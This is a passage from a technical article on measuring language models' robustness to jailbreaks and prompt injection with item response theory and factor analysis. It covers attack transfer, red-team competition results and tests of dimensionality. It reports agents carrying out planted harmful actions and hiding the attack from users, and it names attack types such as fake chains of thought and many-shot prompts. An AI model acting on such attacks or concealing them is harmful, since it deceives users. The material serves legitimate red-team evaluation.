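| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 | 454 | 1–5% | over 10% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 0% | 1% on Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

For nearly every target, attacks from more robust models worked better, as the Rasch model predicts. This comparison holds the target fixed, so the target's ASR can't explain the pattern.

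The figures for Opus come from only 44 attacks, so its transfer rate of 44% has a 95% interval of roughly 30% to 59%. The real uncertainty is larger because the attacks are related. Participants broke Opus in only 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds. If those scenarios were easy to attack on any model, some of the high transfer from Opus reflects the choice of scenario.

The 0% success rate of Qwen's attacks on Opus is less striking than it looks beside 44–81%, because few attacks from the other models beat Opus either. In the reruns, about 67 of the 2,679 attacks beat Opus, and at least 22 of those had originally beaten it. Attacks from the other models therefore succeeded on Opus at most about 1.7% of the time. At that rate, about five of Qwen's 276 attacks would have succeeded. None did, so they were probably weaker than average.

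The reruns on each attack's source model are harder to explain. If attackers had used the same mix of attacks on every model, first successes on robust models would more often be due to luck, and those attacks would work again less often. Instead, attacks on the Claude and GPT models worked again at least half the time, about as often as those on Gemini 2.5 Pro, Nova 1 Premier and Qwen3 VL. Participants may have used stronger attacks on the robust models or tailored them more closely, and both explanations are compatible with a single scale.

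Some models also changed rank between the competition and the reruns. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest ASR in the competition, but in the reruns only 45% of the attacks succeeded against it, compared with 53% for Qwen3 VL and 51% for Nova 1 Premier. The reruns included the attacks collected against each model, and Gemini had contributed the most. That would tend to make Gemini look more vulnerable, so it can't explain why Gemini did better. The original ranking more likely depended on which attacks people tried on each model.

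Success rates also varied by type of agent. Across all models, attacks succeeded 4.8% of the time on agents that called software tools, 3.1% on agents that operated a computer screen, and 2.5% on coding agents. But two models were more vulnerable on computer use than on tool use. Gemini 2.5 Pro's ASR was 16.2% on computer use and 8.9% on tool use, and Opus's was 1.1% and 0.6%. Under the Rasch model, if one set of attacks is harder than another for one model to resist, it should be harder for every model. However, these rates come from the original competition, so participants may have tried better computer-use attacks on Gemini and Opus.

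### One outcome made of two behaviours

For an attack in the Arena to succeed, the agent usually had to carry out the harmful action (a failure to resist) and give no sign of the attack in its reply to the user (a failure to disclose). Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply gave no sign of the attack in about 53% of those cases. Multiplying the two rates gives its attack success rate (ASR) of 8.5%.

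Dziemian and colleagues found no consistent relationship between the two behaviours across all the models. Nova 2 Lite was more robust than Nova 1 Premier overall, but once it had carried out the action, it was more likely to pass the second test (37.8% compared with 33.2%). Claude Opus 4.5 did well on both, with a rate of 23.7% on the second, where lower is better.

An IRT model fitted only to the final verdicts would combine resistance and disclosure in one θ. Two tested models could then have the same θ even if one rarely obeys planted instructions and the other often obeys but tells the user. The problem comes from how success is defined, so it would remain even if resistance alone were one-dimensional. Recording the two judgements separately would let an analyst test whether they need separate traits.

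### Weaknesses shared within a family

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports an earlier competition from the same organisers, with about 1.8 million attempts by almost 2,000 participants on 22 models. Attacks on more robust models again transferred better. But transfer was also high between related models, such as Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, or GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, which suggests there may be another dimension.

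Related models often have similar robustness, so this pattern alone doesn't contradict a single scale. A fair test would take attacks that beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet and try them on two targets with equal θ, only one of which is a Claude model. If a single scale is enough, the attacks should succeed equally often against both. If they succeed more often against the Claude model, and attacks from a GPT model don't show the same difference, the two Claude models share something that θ leaves out.

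In the competition's one example of this kind, a single attack template, used with small changes, produced policy violations in 58%, 50% and 45% of the scenarios on three Gemini models. It did so in only 33% on Llama 3.3 70B, although Llama was among the most vulnerable targets overall. The template may exploit something the Gemini models share. But the organisers chose it after seeing which attacks worked widely, so the gap may overstate how much model family matters for a typical attack.

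Angell and colleagues studied such similarities more systematically. Besides their experiment with retrained models, they tested 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on 10,329 jailbreak prompts, made by applying 33 strategies to 313 harmful requests. They drew ten responses to each prompt. They measured an attack's strength on the source model by its average harmfulness score, and counted the attack as a success on the target if at least one of the ten responses scored 0.5 or more out of 1.

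They then asked how well strength on the source predicts success on the target. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures this. It is the chance that a randomly chosen attack that works on the target was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen attack that doesn't. A useless predictor scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. AUROC is a better measure here than a transfer rate because making the target easier to attack doesn't automatically raise AUROC.

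To measure similarity between models, Angell and colleagues gave them 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded how each model represented the prompts internally. For every prompt, they found the 100 others that the model represented most similarly, then checked how much two models agreed on these neighbours. Pairs of models with high similarity always had a high AUROC, but so did some pairs with low similarity.

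This result doesn't rule out a single scale, because the study doesn't hold θ fixed and AUROC can depend on θ. If a source model resists nearly every attack, most attacks have a strength near zero and their order is mostly noise. Similar models may also have similar sizes and θ values, so robustness or ability could explain some of the relationship. For instance, small models may fail to understand attacks in code or in less common languages.

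The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, which should have fewer such problems. But only six of the 20 models are that large, and three of those are versions of Llama with 70 billion parameters. The six models form 15 pairs, too few to separate the effect of similarity from the effect of belonging to the same family.

High transfer between dissimilar models suggests that some weaknesses are common to most language models. *SoK* found that the attack method with the highest average transfer, about 43%, relies on models' general tendency to continue a text the way it began. A single scale suits such weaknesses well, since models may differ mainly in how strongly their safety training counteracts them.

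### Are the same prompts hard for every model?

Transfer rates count each attack as a success or a failure. Another approach ranks requests or prompts by how often or how quickly they succeed, then compares the rankings between models.

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) give an early example in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, which introduced the Best-of-N attack. For each of 159 harmful requests, they counted how many tries it took to get a harmful answer, up to a limit of 10,000. The rankings of requests by number of tries usually had correlations of 0.6 to 0.8 between models, so requests that took many tries on one model tended to take many on the others.

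These correlations may be close to the highest possible, because the number of tries before a first success depends heavily on luck. Suppose the requests' chances of success on each try typically differ from the average by a factor of about 12. The logarithms of the number of tries would then correlate at only about 0.8 between two separate runs on the same model. A correlation of 0.7 between two different models would therefore suggest that they differ little in which requests succeed most easily.

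Correlations with the other models were unusually low, at 0.3 to 0.5, for a version of Llama 3 with circuit breaking, a defence that disrupts the model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful text. Hughes and colleagues suggest that circuit breaking provides a qualitatively different kind of protection. Nearly half the requests never succeeded against this model and so tied for last place, and these ties could also weaken the correlations. But Gemini 1.5 Pro resisted about as many requests, and Hughes and colleagues don't report the same drop for it. A new type of defence may therefore change which requests are hard to resist as well as how robust the model is.

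The rankings concern requests, not fixed prompts, because the attack generates new wording on every try. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) used fixed prompts and much more closely matched models. For each of 25 sets of training data, they took three one-billion-parameter models that differed only in the random seed, which sets a model's initial values and the order in which it sees the data. They then made two versions of each model with the same safety training but the examples in a different order, giving 150 models.

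Every model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times. Chang and colleagues calculated how often each prompt got past a model's refusals and correlated these rates between models, correcting for the noise from having only 20 responses per prompt.

| What the two models share | Correlation between their rates |
|---|---|
| Initial training run | 0.984 |
| Training data only | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

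If two models had the same θ, any one-dimensional IRT model would predict the same chance of success for both on every prompt, and the correlation between their success rates would be 1. Modest differences in θ should lower it only a little. A correlation of 0.811 means that one model's rates account for about two-thirds of the variation in the other's, so much of a prompt's difficulty is shared between the models, but a substantial part is specific to each training run.

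Some of the agreement comes from jailbreak templates that are strong everywhere and requests that are easy everywhere. On a subset of 1,212 prompts, Chang and colleagues estimated these two effects for each model and subtracted them, leaving the effect of pairing a particular template with a particular request. The gap in correlation between models from the same run and models from different runs then grew from 0.210 to 0.525, so much of what is specific to a run lies in these combinations.

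This matters in practice to a red team that tests only one model. The best of 91 templates on one model was also the best on the other in 67% of pairs from the same training run, but in only 27% of pairs from different runs. The most successful tenth of prompts on one model still succeeded only about 7% less often on a model from a different run with the same data. A single scale would therefore be good at predicting which prompts work well across models, but bad at predicting which one works best on a given model.

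Adding a second or third trait might not help. Extra traits are useful when groups of models share weaknesses, and models with the same training data were only slightly more alike than models with different data. If each training run has its own quirks, they will look like noise in a table of unrelated models. Training data still accounted for about half the variation between models in average compliance rate, so it had more influence on a model's overall robustness than on which prompts broke it.

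All 150 models are small, and nearly all the results use the same safety training data. Commercial models differ much more in θ, which should make the shared scale easier to see in transfer between them. They also differ in architecture and safety training, which might create shared weaknesses that Chang and colleagues couldn't observe.

### Image classifiers as a contrast

Researchers studied transfer in image classifiers long before jailbreaks existed. An attacker slightly changes the pixels of a picture so that a classifier mislabels it. The main defence is adversarial training, in which developers train the classifier on such altered pictures.

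Transfer from a robust classifier to a weak one can be poor. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared a standard classifier with an adversarially trained one of the same architecture, using a basic attack that could change each pixel by at most 4 steps out of 255. Pictures made to fool the standard classifier succeeded against it every time and against the robust one 0.4% of the time. Pictures made to fool the robust classifier succeeded against it 32.2% of the time and against the standard one 5.6% of the time.

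The rates still differ between the two directions, but the attacks barely nest, since pictures made for the robust classifier fooled it almost six times as often as they fooled the supposedly weaker one. Heavily tailoring attacks to one classifier produces this pattern.

Larger changes to the pictures give a different result. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, allowed changes of up to 16 steps per pixel. They made the attacks using small classifiers and tested them on larger ones. The table shows how many of the altered pictures the larger classifiers still classified correctly, so a lower figure means better transfer.

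| Attacks made on | Adversarially trained targets | Standard targets |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained classifiers | 13% | 27% |
| Standard classifiers | 48% | 33% |

Attacks made on robust classifiers transferred better to both kinds of target than attacks made on standard classifiers, as attacks from robust language models do. But no single ranking of the targets fits the results, because adversarially trained targets did worse than standard ones against attacks from robust classifiers and better against attacks from standard classifiers. Attacks being tailored to the classifier they were made on can't explain this reversal, because none of the targets was a source. The adversarially trained classifiers seem to share weaknesses that the standard ones lack.

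Part of the difference between the two studies comes from the size of the changes. Wang and colleagues argue that changes of 16 steps can damage a picture enough to confuse many classifiers without exploiting any weakness they share. Awad and colleagues also count every wrong label, even when the target would have mislabelled the original picture. Those mistakes would lower a target's accuracy in both rows, so they don't explain why the order reverses.

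Most prompts in TRAP and the two competitions came from people or general templates, and such prompts often rely on ideas that work on many models. The image attacks are more like the strings that GCG optimises against one language model. A red team with many optimised strings in its table should therefore expect less nesting than TRAP shows, even if its models differ just as much in robustness.

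## Testing whether one dimension is enough

TRAP's successful attacks nest well, with an H of 0.64, but two closely related traits could produce nesting just as good. Analysts test whether one trait is enough by looking for associations in the table that a single trait doesn't explain.

Wermuth and Marchetti (2013), in *Star graphs induce tetrad correlations*, repeat a warning from Holland and Rosenbaum that a single latent variable with enough levels can reproduce any table of yes-or-no results. Each level could stand for one complete pattern of successes and failures. The usual tests for one dimension therefore also have to assume something about how the trait works, such as a response curve that always rises with θ or a trait with a normal distribution. A table can fail the test because one of those assumptions is wrong, even if robustness has only one dimension.

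Few real tables are strictly one-dimensional. Psychometricians often accept essential unidimensionality instead, which means one dominant trait plus minor ones so weak that the average association left between items after accounting for the dominant trait shrinks towards zero as the test gets longer.

An invented table of results helps show what each test can detect. It covers ten role-play attacks and ten hidden-instruction attacks, all run on a very large number of models. Resistance to each type of attack is a separate trait, and the two traits correlate at 0.7. Results for two attacks correlate at 0.5 if the attacks are of the same type and at 0.35 if they are of different types. If we pick two models at random, there is about a 25% chance that one is better at resisting role-play and the other is better at resisting hidden instructions. This table would still count as one-dimensional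 under several common tests.

### False factors in yes-or-no data

Most of the tests start from correlations. Factor analysis explains the correlations between the columns of a table by a few unobserved factors, and a column's loading is its correlation with a factor. The columns can be attacks or models. With 13 models and 500 attacks, the correlation between two attacks is calculated from only 13 results, and that between two models from 500, so a small red team will usually do better to correlate the models.

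When success rates differ, ordinary correlations can create false factors, which psychometricians call difficulty factors. Suppose the same 10% of attacks beat both of two robust models, and the same 50%, including that 10%, beat both of two weak models. The two robust models then correlate at 1, and so do the two weak ones. But a robust and a weak model correlate at only 0.33, because the weak model falls to many attacks that the robust one resists. A factor analysis would find two groups of models, although the results fit a single scale perfectly.

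Tetrachoric correlations avoid this problem. They treat each yes-or-no result as a continuous score cut at a threshold, so an attack succeeds if its strength against a model exceeds that model's threshold. Takayama and Shimizu describe the standard two-step calculation. The analyst first sets each model's threshold from the success rate of attacks against that model. Then, for each pair of models, the analyst finds the correlation between two normally distributed scores that best reproduces the number of attacks that succeed against both models, neither model, only the first, and only the second. In the example above, all the correlations become 1 and the false factor disappears.

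The correction assumes that the scores are normally distributed. Wermuth and Marchetti prove that if the latent variable has only two levels, ordinary correlations follow the one-factor pattern exactly. A pool of weak and very strong attacks, with few in between, may be closer to the two-level case.

Tetrachoric correlations also need a lot of data. In *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, Sharma, Nadela and Matteson (2026) calculated them for 428 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions, from the answers of 29 language models. No set of continuous scores could have produced the resulting correlation matrix, so they couldn't use it for a standard factor analysis.

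### Eigenvalues and parallel analysis

The quickest check uses the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix. Each eigenvalue measures the variance along one weighted combination of the columns, and a first eigenvalue much larger than the second suggests a dominant trait. Zhang and colleagues required the ratio of the first to the second to be above 3 before fitting a single scale. *Development and Calibration of the PREMIUM Item Bank*, a study of a questionnaire for psychiatric patients, uses a threshold of 4.

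The invented table has eigenvalues of 9 and 2, so its ratio of 4.5 passes both rules despite the two traits. Cronbach's alpha, a popular measure of how consistent a set of items is, is 0.94 for the same table. Alpha is even less suitable than the ratio for testing whether one dimension is enough, because it rises with the number of items, as simulations in *Refactor Analysis* (2026) illustrate.

Parallel analysis, which John Horn proposed in 1965, replaces the fixed rule with a comparison to random data. The analyst generates many random tables of the same size as the real one and keeps a factor if its eigenvalue exceeds the 95th percentile of the random eigenvalues at the same rank. The number of factors kept depends on how the analysis is done. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues ran two versions on the same set of eight benchmark scores, and one kept three factors while the other kept two. For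 a table of 134 models and about 5,000 items, they shuffled the table to produce the random data and found up to 22 components. They treated 22 as an upper bound because shuffling overcounts components when there are far fewer models than items.

Tables simulated from a fitted one-trait model are a better comparison for judging a second trait than random tables, which have no traits at all. The simulated tables should have the same number of models, attacks and tries as the real one, and their second eigenvalues show how large that eigenvalue gets by chance. Sharma and colleagues used this kind of simulation to calibrate their tests. The method works for almost any statistic, and it also shows how much of the variation comes from running each attack only once.

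### Why three models can't test a single factor

Under one factor, the correlation between two models is the product of their loadings, r₁₂ = λ₁λ₂. With three models there are three correlations and three loadings, so we can solve for the loadings exactly:

λ₁ = √(r₁₂r₁₃ / r₂₃).

In an example from Wermuth and Marchetti, correlations of 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56 give loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The fit is perfect, as it would be for most other sets of three correlations. The exceptions, called Heywood cases, require an impossible loading. For instance, correlations of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1 give a first loading of 1.73, but a loading is a correlation and cannot exceed 1.

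A fourth model brings the number of correlations to six but adds only one loading. There are three ways to split four models into two pairs, and under one factor all three give the same product:

r₁₂r₃₄ = r₁₃r₂₄ = r₁₄r₂₃ = λ₁λ₂λ₃λ₄.

Charles Spearman and his colleagues developed this condition in early research on intelligence. It works equally well on attacks, and it detects the two traits in the invented table. For two role-play attacks and two with hidden instructions, pairing by type gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, while each of the other two pairings gives 0.35 × 0.35 = 0.12.

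### The four-model test on TRAP

The overlaps recovered from the transfer rates in Korgul and colleagues are enough to run this test. A common approximation to the tetrachoric correlation is

cos(π / (1 + √odds ratio)).

For GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, 72 attacks beat both models, 494 beat neither, 8 beat only GPT-5 and 56 beat only Claude. The odds ratio is (72 × 494)/(8 × 56), or about 79, and the approximate correlation is 0.95. The table gives the results for these two models with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-OSS-120B. Its last column uses tetrachoric correlations that we computed numerically.

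| Split into pairs | Approximate correlations | Product | Product, solved numerically |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5–Claude and Gemini–GPT-OSS | 0.95 and 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| GPT-5–GPT-OSS and Claude–Gemini | 0.83 and 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5–Gemini and Claude–GPT-OSS | 0.76 and 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.50 |

The approximation is rough when success rates are low. It gives a GPT-5–Claude correlation of 0.95, while the numerical solution gives 0.92. But with either method, the product that includes GPT-5–Claude is well above the other two. Ordinary correlations would have exaggerated the difference, with products of 0.32, 0.21 and 0.19.

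GPT-5 and Claude may therefore share something that the other two models lack. The product also includes the correlation between Gemini and GPT-OSS, which could be the unusual one instead. That is less likely because the product containing the GPT-5–Claude correlation is still the largest when DeepSeek-R1 replaces GPT-OSS, at 0.60 compared with 0.47 and 0.48. It is also the largest when DeepSeek-R1 replaces Gemini, but by a smaller margin, at 0.57 compared with 0.52 and 0.49.

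Korgul and colleagues report some similarities between GPT-5 and Claude that fit this explanation. Buttons accounted for 96% of successful attacks on GPT-5 and 88% of those on Claude, compared with 70–78% for the other models. GPT-5 and Claude were also most vulnerable to fake chains of thought and to many-shot prompts, which give a model a series of examples to imitate.

But a single robustness trait could produce the same pattern if attacks vary in discrimination. In the 2PL, a(θ − b) equals aθ − ab. Attacks can then differ in two quantities, a and ab, even though models differ only in θ, so a factor analysis of the models will give two factors. In that case, the largest product should come from pairing the two most robust models together and the two least robust together. The smallest should come from pairing the most robust with the least robust and the middle two together. TRAP's three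 products are in this order. The result is evidence against the Rasch model, which makes every a equal, but not against every one-dimensional model.

We also can't put error bars on the products using only the published percentages. All six correlations come from the same attacks, and their errors depend on how often the same attack beat three or four models, which only item-level data would show. The largest product would be in line with the other two if about 54 attacks had beaten both GPT-5 and Claude, instead of 72. Each of the 18 tasks contributed 35 attacks, so a single task whose attacks were unusually successful against both models could explain the whole difference.

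The eigenvalue rule would not have detected the mismatch, because the first eigenvalue is about 9 times the second for the five TRAP models other than Llama 4 Maverick. Maverick is excluded because its low success rate may reflect incompetence.

### Fit indices for the whole table

Checking every set of four models by hand soon becomes impractical. Six models have 15 correlations and six loadings, leaving nine conditions to test, and statistical software can test them together. It fits one factor and calculates χ² (chi-squared), which grows with the gap between the observed and predicted correlations. Two indices then adjust χ² for the number of conditions, df, and the sample size, N:

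RMSEA = √(max(χ² − df, 0) / (df·(N − 1)))

CFI = 1 − (χ² − df) / (χ²₀ − df₀).

RMSEA, the root mean square error of approximation, measures the misfit per condition. CFI, the comparative fit index, compares the misfit with that of a baseline (subscript 0) in which the columns are unrelated. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues count an RMSEA below 0.06 as a close fit and a CFI above 0.95 as acceptable. The PREMIUM study allows an RMSEA of up to 0.08.

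RMSEA is unreliable when there are few conditions to test. With four models and 100 attacks, a perfectly one-dimensional table would have an RMSEA above 0.14 about one time in twenty. RMSEA and CFI can also disagree. On their eight benchmark scores, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues got an acceptable CFI with three factors, but RMSEA did not show a close fit with any number of factors. Related attacks are another problem. The software would treat TRAP's 630 attacks as independent, which inflates χ² and makes small misfits look certain.

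### Residual correlations

If the overall fit is poor, Wendy Yen's Q3 statistic can help locate the problem. After fitting an item response model, the analyst calculates each cell's residual, which is the actual result minus the predicted probability. Q3 is the correlation between two columns' residuals. A high value means that the two columns have something in common that θ doesn't capture.

Even when one trait is enough, Q3 is slightly negative on average. *Examining Clinical Opinion and Experience Regarding Utilization of Plain Radiography*, a survey of chiropractors, quotes Yen's figure of about −1/(n − 1) for n items. This is negligible with 500 attacks as the items, but with six models as the items it is −0.2, so a Q3 of zero between two models would be higher than expected. *Rasch analysis for development and reduction of Symptom Questionnaire for Visual Dysfunctions* follows advice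 to flag item pairs whose Q3 is more than 0.2 above the average Q3.

This cut-off is useless for pairs of attacks when there are only 13 models, because correlations based on 13 results vary so much that about a quarter of all pairs would exceed it by chance. With 500 attacks, that is roughly 30,000 of the 125,000 pairs. Averaging over many pairs reduces this noise. Zhang and colleagues compared the average Q3 for prompts in the same harm category with the average for prompts in different categories. But a small cluster may barely change an average. If ten of 100 role-play attacks are near-copies with a Q3 of 0.8 between them, they raise the category's average by only 0.007.

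### DIMTEST and DETECT

Two older methods test for leftover association between attack results without assuming a logistic curve. To run DIMTEST, which William Stout introduced in 1987, the analyst picks a small set of attacks that may depend on a separate trait, such as those with hidden instructions. The procedure groups the models by how many of the remaining attacks they resisted, and within each group adds up the covariances between the results of the chosen attacks. If one trait is enough, the total should be close to zero, apart from a bias that the procedure corrects for. If the analyst chose the attacks because their results looked odd, testing them on the same data will produce false alarms, so the analyst should choose them using one half of the data and test them on the other.

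DETECT searches for groups of attacks instead of testing a given one. For every pair of attacks, it calculates the covariance among models with equal scores. It then looks for the grouping that gives the highest average when covariances are added for pairs in the same group and subtracted for pairs in different groups. By convention, this average is multiplied by 100, and a result below 0.2 is taken to mean that the data are essentially unidimensional, while one above 1 is taken to mean that they are strongly multidimensional. The search will find some grouping even in noise, so the analyst should check the result on fresh data.

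Neither method is much use with 13 models, since few of them will have the same score. A red team can match attacks instead of models. On TRAP, it could take the attacks that beat exactly two of the four models other than GPT-5 and Claude, and check whether those that succeed against GPT-5 are still more likely to succeed against Claude. Matching on only four models is crude, so some association would remain even if there were only one trait. Simulating tables with one trait would show how much association to expect.

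### How much the general trait explains

With enough data, any real table will fail an exact test of unidimensionality. Bifactor models measure how much the failure matters. Each attack loads on a general trait shared by all attacks and on one group trait shared only by attacks of its type. The explained common variance (ECV) is the general trait's share of the total squared loadings. Omega hierarchical (ω_h) is the share of the variance in total scores that comes from the general trait.

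In the invented table, each attack has a squared loading of 0.35 on the general trait and 0.15 on its group trait. The ECV is 0.35/0.5, or 0.70, and ω_h is 0.78. Both pass the usual thresholds. *Development of the short Creative Expression Interest Scale* uses a minimum of 0.70 for ω_h. *Towards standardized patient reported physical function outcome reporting* accepted one dataset as essentially one-dimensional because its ω_h was above 0.70 and its ECV above 0.60, although a single-factor model had failed on every fit index.

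These thresholds make more sense for a questionnaire that produces one total score than for a red team. In the invented table, the role-play trait accounts for about 27% of the variance in a score based only on role-play attacks, so a team that cares about role-play would lose important information by using the total. The values also depend on the mix of attacks, because the "general" trait will mostly reflect whichever attack type is most common.

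### Predicting hidden results

For practical purposes, the most direct test is to compare how well a one-trait model and a two-trait model predict held-out results. The analyst should hold out near-copies of an attack together, because otherwise the second trait can improve predictions just by capturing the similarity between copies.

When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted one to four traits to their item-level data, AIC improved with each added trait. BIC was best with two traits, and the gains on held-out models became small after three.

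In that comparison, adding the second trait raised the held-out log-likelihood by 14,718, a gain that is statistically decisive but small per response. Across about 677,000 responses, the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the actual results rose from 66.0% to 67.4%. The improvement may be much larger for particular models or types of attack, so it is worth calculating separately for each.

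If adding a second trait doesn't improve predictions, that trait may still exist. With 13 models, the estimates of it may be so noisy that the one-trait model predicts better.

### False passes and false alarms

Tests for extra traits often miss them when the sample of models is small. Sharma and colleagues simulated 29 models answering 428 questions that depended on two abilities, and recorded how often four statistics detected the second ability. The table shows the most and least sensitive statistics when the abilities were strongly correlated. The last column gives the chance that, of two randomly chosen models, the one with more of the first ability has less of the second. We calculated it assuming normally distributed abilities.

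| Correlation between abilities | Detected by the best statistic | Detected by the worst | Pairs ranked differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 37% | 9% | 14% |
| 0.8 | 79% | 21% | 20% |
| 0.7 | 97% | 37% | 25% |

When the two abilities were correlated at 0.9, even the best statistic missed the second ability in most simulations, although about one pair of models in seven would rank differently on the two abilities. A red team with 13 models would probably miss it more often. The simulations also assumed that the analyst knew which questions belonged together. The best statistic measured how well the subject labels explained the main patterns in the answers, so it could miss a trait that cut across subjects.

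In the same simulations, even when there was only one ability, the lowest correlation between a subject's ability estimate and the overall estimate averaged 0.82. An analyst who expected a correlation of 1 could easily mistake the gap for evidence of a separate ability.

Near-identical model variants can cause errors whether models are the columns or the sample. If the columns are models, four settings of one model will correlate strongly and look like a separate factor. If the models are the sample, counting each of 16 models four times multiplies χ² by about four without adding evidence. Near-duplicate attacks cause the same problems. Repeating the analysis with only one member of each family shows whether the result depends on the near-duplicates.

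A judge can also create a false trait by wrongly flagging responses to one attack format, because the results for all attacks in that format will then rise and fall together for reasons unrelated to robustness. Random errors instead weaken every correlation and make real traits harder to find. Sharma and colleagues warn that counting missing answers as wrong can also create false groups if the missing answers are concentrated in certain subjects. A red team would have this problem if a provider's filter blocked weapons prompts and the team recorded every block as resistance by the model.

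A real factor may still be unrelated to the skill under test. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* analysed simple deduction puzzles about which animal another animal fears. The items formed three clusters that followed the answer word. All 240 items with the answer "sheep" were in one cluster, and 326 of the 332 with the answer "wolf" were in another. Models evidently differed in which animals they tended to name. Before calling a second factor "resistance to role-play", a red team should read the attacks that load on it and check whether they also share a length, a language or a web page.

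### Strictly one-dimensional or close enough

A red team can separate the statistical question from the practical one by deciding in advance what it will use θ for and how large an error it can accept. For example, a team choosing between two models might accept a single scale if the success rate it predicts for every type of attack is within five percentage points of the rate predicted by an item response model with more traits. The team can then run the tests, compare the results with those from simulated one-trait tables, and consider the statistical and practical answers together.

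| Test against simulated one-trait tables | Error in the intended use | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| No misfit, and the tests would probably have detected a second trait | Within the limit | Treat the table as strictly one-dimensional |
| Clear misfit | Within the limit | Use one scale for this purpose and report the misfit |
| No misfit, but the tests were weak | Within the limit | Use one scale for this purpose without claiming that robustness has one dimension |
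| Any result | Above the limit | Report results by type of attack, or fit more traits |

Whether one dimension is enough can depend on how the scale will be used. A single scale may rank models well on a fixed mix of attacks but predict poorly how they will handle a type of attack that was rare in that mix. On TRAP, the strong nesting supports using one scale to rank the models roughly. It is still unclear whether the scale is strictly one-dimensional, because the mismatch in the four-model test could come from a weakness that GPT-5 and Claude share, from attacks that differ in discrimination, or from a single unusual task.

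## Fitting more than one trait

If one scale predicts some type of attack too poorly for its intended use, the analyst can give each model several traits. Multidimensional item response theory (MIRT) does this by extending the 2PL:

P(resist) = σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + … − d).

Each θ is the model's position on one trait. Each a is the attack's loading on that trait, or how sharply the attack's success falls as the trait rises. Loadings here are slopes, so they can exceed 1, unlike the correlations in factor analysis. The intercept, d, sets the attack's overall strength. The attack succeeds with probability σ(d) against a model that scores zero on every trait.

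An attack with loadings of 1 and 0.5 and d = 1 succeeds half the time against a model with traits (1, 0) and against one with traits (0, 2), because the traits, weighted by the loadings, sum to 1 in both cases. Both points lie on a line of trait combinations at which the attack succeeds half the time, so the attack no longer has a single difficulty b. The nearest equivalent is the distance from the origin to that line, d/√(a₁² + a₂²), which is 0.89 here.

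Some authors would like a difficulty for each trait. *Multi-Dimensional Item Response Theory and the Force Concept Inventory* (2018), which applied MIRT to a physics test, calls it unfortunate that the model gives only one d per question. Writing the formula as a sum of terms aₖ(θₖ − bₖ) doesn't solve this, because the predictions depend only on the total of the aₖbₖ, and many sets of b values give the same total. The sign before d also varies between papers. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues add d where the formula above subtracts it, so their strongest attacks would have the lowest d.

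### Two models with opposite weaknesses

Suppose trait 1 is resistance to role-play and trait 2 is resistance to hidden instructions. Model A is at (2, 0) and model B is at (0, 2). Half the attacks load only on the role-play trait and half load only on the hidden-instruction trait. Every attack has a loading of 1 on its trait and d = 1.

| Type of attack | Beats A | Beats B | Beats both |
|---|---|---|---|
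| Role-play | 27% | 73% | 20% |
| Hidden instructions | 73% | 27% | 20% |
| All | 50% | 50% | 20% |

Both models have an ASR of 50%. The transfer rate in each direction is 19.7/50, or 39%, which is below the 50% expected if the models failed independently. An attack that beats A is probably a hidden-instruction attack, which B is good at resisting.

No single scale with positive discriminations can produce this result. If A were more robust than B on such a scale, every attack would be less likely to beat A, and A's ASR would be lower. Equal ASRs therefore mean equal θ, so each attack is equally likely to beat either model. Attacks that beat one model would be at least as strong as the average attack, so transfer would be at least 50%.

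The argument holds only if the two models have equal ASRs. In the earlier pool of two attacks with different discriminations, transfer from the robust model to the weak one was 68%, below the weak model's ASR of 75%, although the models differed on only one trait. A red team that finds transfer below chance should check that the two models have similar ASRs before concluding that robustness has a second dimension.

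### Rotating the axes

Other pairs of traits would fit this example equally well. We could replace each model's two traits with their sum and their difference, both divided by √2. A moves to (1.41, 1.41) and B to (1.41, −1.41). If we transform the loadings in the same way, role-play attacks have loadings of (0.71, 0.71) and hidden-instruction attacks have (0.71, −0.71). A's total for role-play is still 0.71 × 1.41 + 0.71 × 1.41 = 2, and every other prediction is unchanged.

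In the original description, the models have two separate skills. In the rotated one, they are equal on a general trait and differ on a second trait that contrasts the two types of attack. Both descriptions fit any dataset equally well, so a "general robustness" factor may reflect only a convenient choice of axes. The direction of a trait is also arbitrary, since reversing the sign of the trait and all its loadings leaves the predictions unchanged.

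Software has to fix the axes somehow. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used echelon constraints, which set a few loadings to zero so that one item loads only on the first trait, another only on the first two, and so on. The axes then depend on which items the analyst picked for the constraints. Analysts usually rotate the solution afterwards so that most items load mainly on one trait each, which makes the traits easier to name.

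### Offsetting a weakness

The MIRT formula adds the traits up, so a high score on one can make up for a low score on another. Psychometricians call this a compensatory model. In a non-compensatory model, it can't. Tamano, Hino and Mochihashi (2025), in *Misspecifying Non-Compensatory as Compensatory IRT*, give the example of an equation containing fractions, which a pupil can solve only by knowing both fractions and equations. The probabilities for the separate skills are multiplied:

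P(resist) = σ(a₁(θ₁ − b₁)) × σ(a₂(θ₂ − b₂)).

For attacks, this means a model's weakness on any one trait is enough for the attack to succeed. That suits a table in which each row is a harmful goal and success by any method counts.

It doesn't suit an attack that must pass several defences. There the attacker has to win every time, so the chances of success are the ones to multiply:

P(success) = [1 − σ(a₁(θ₁ − b₁))] × [1 − σ(a₂(θ₂ − b₂))].

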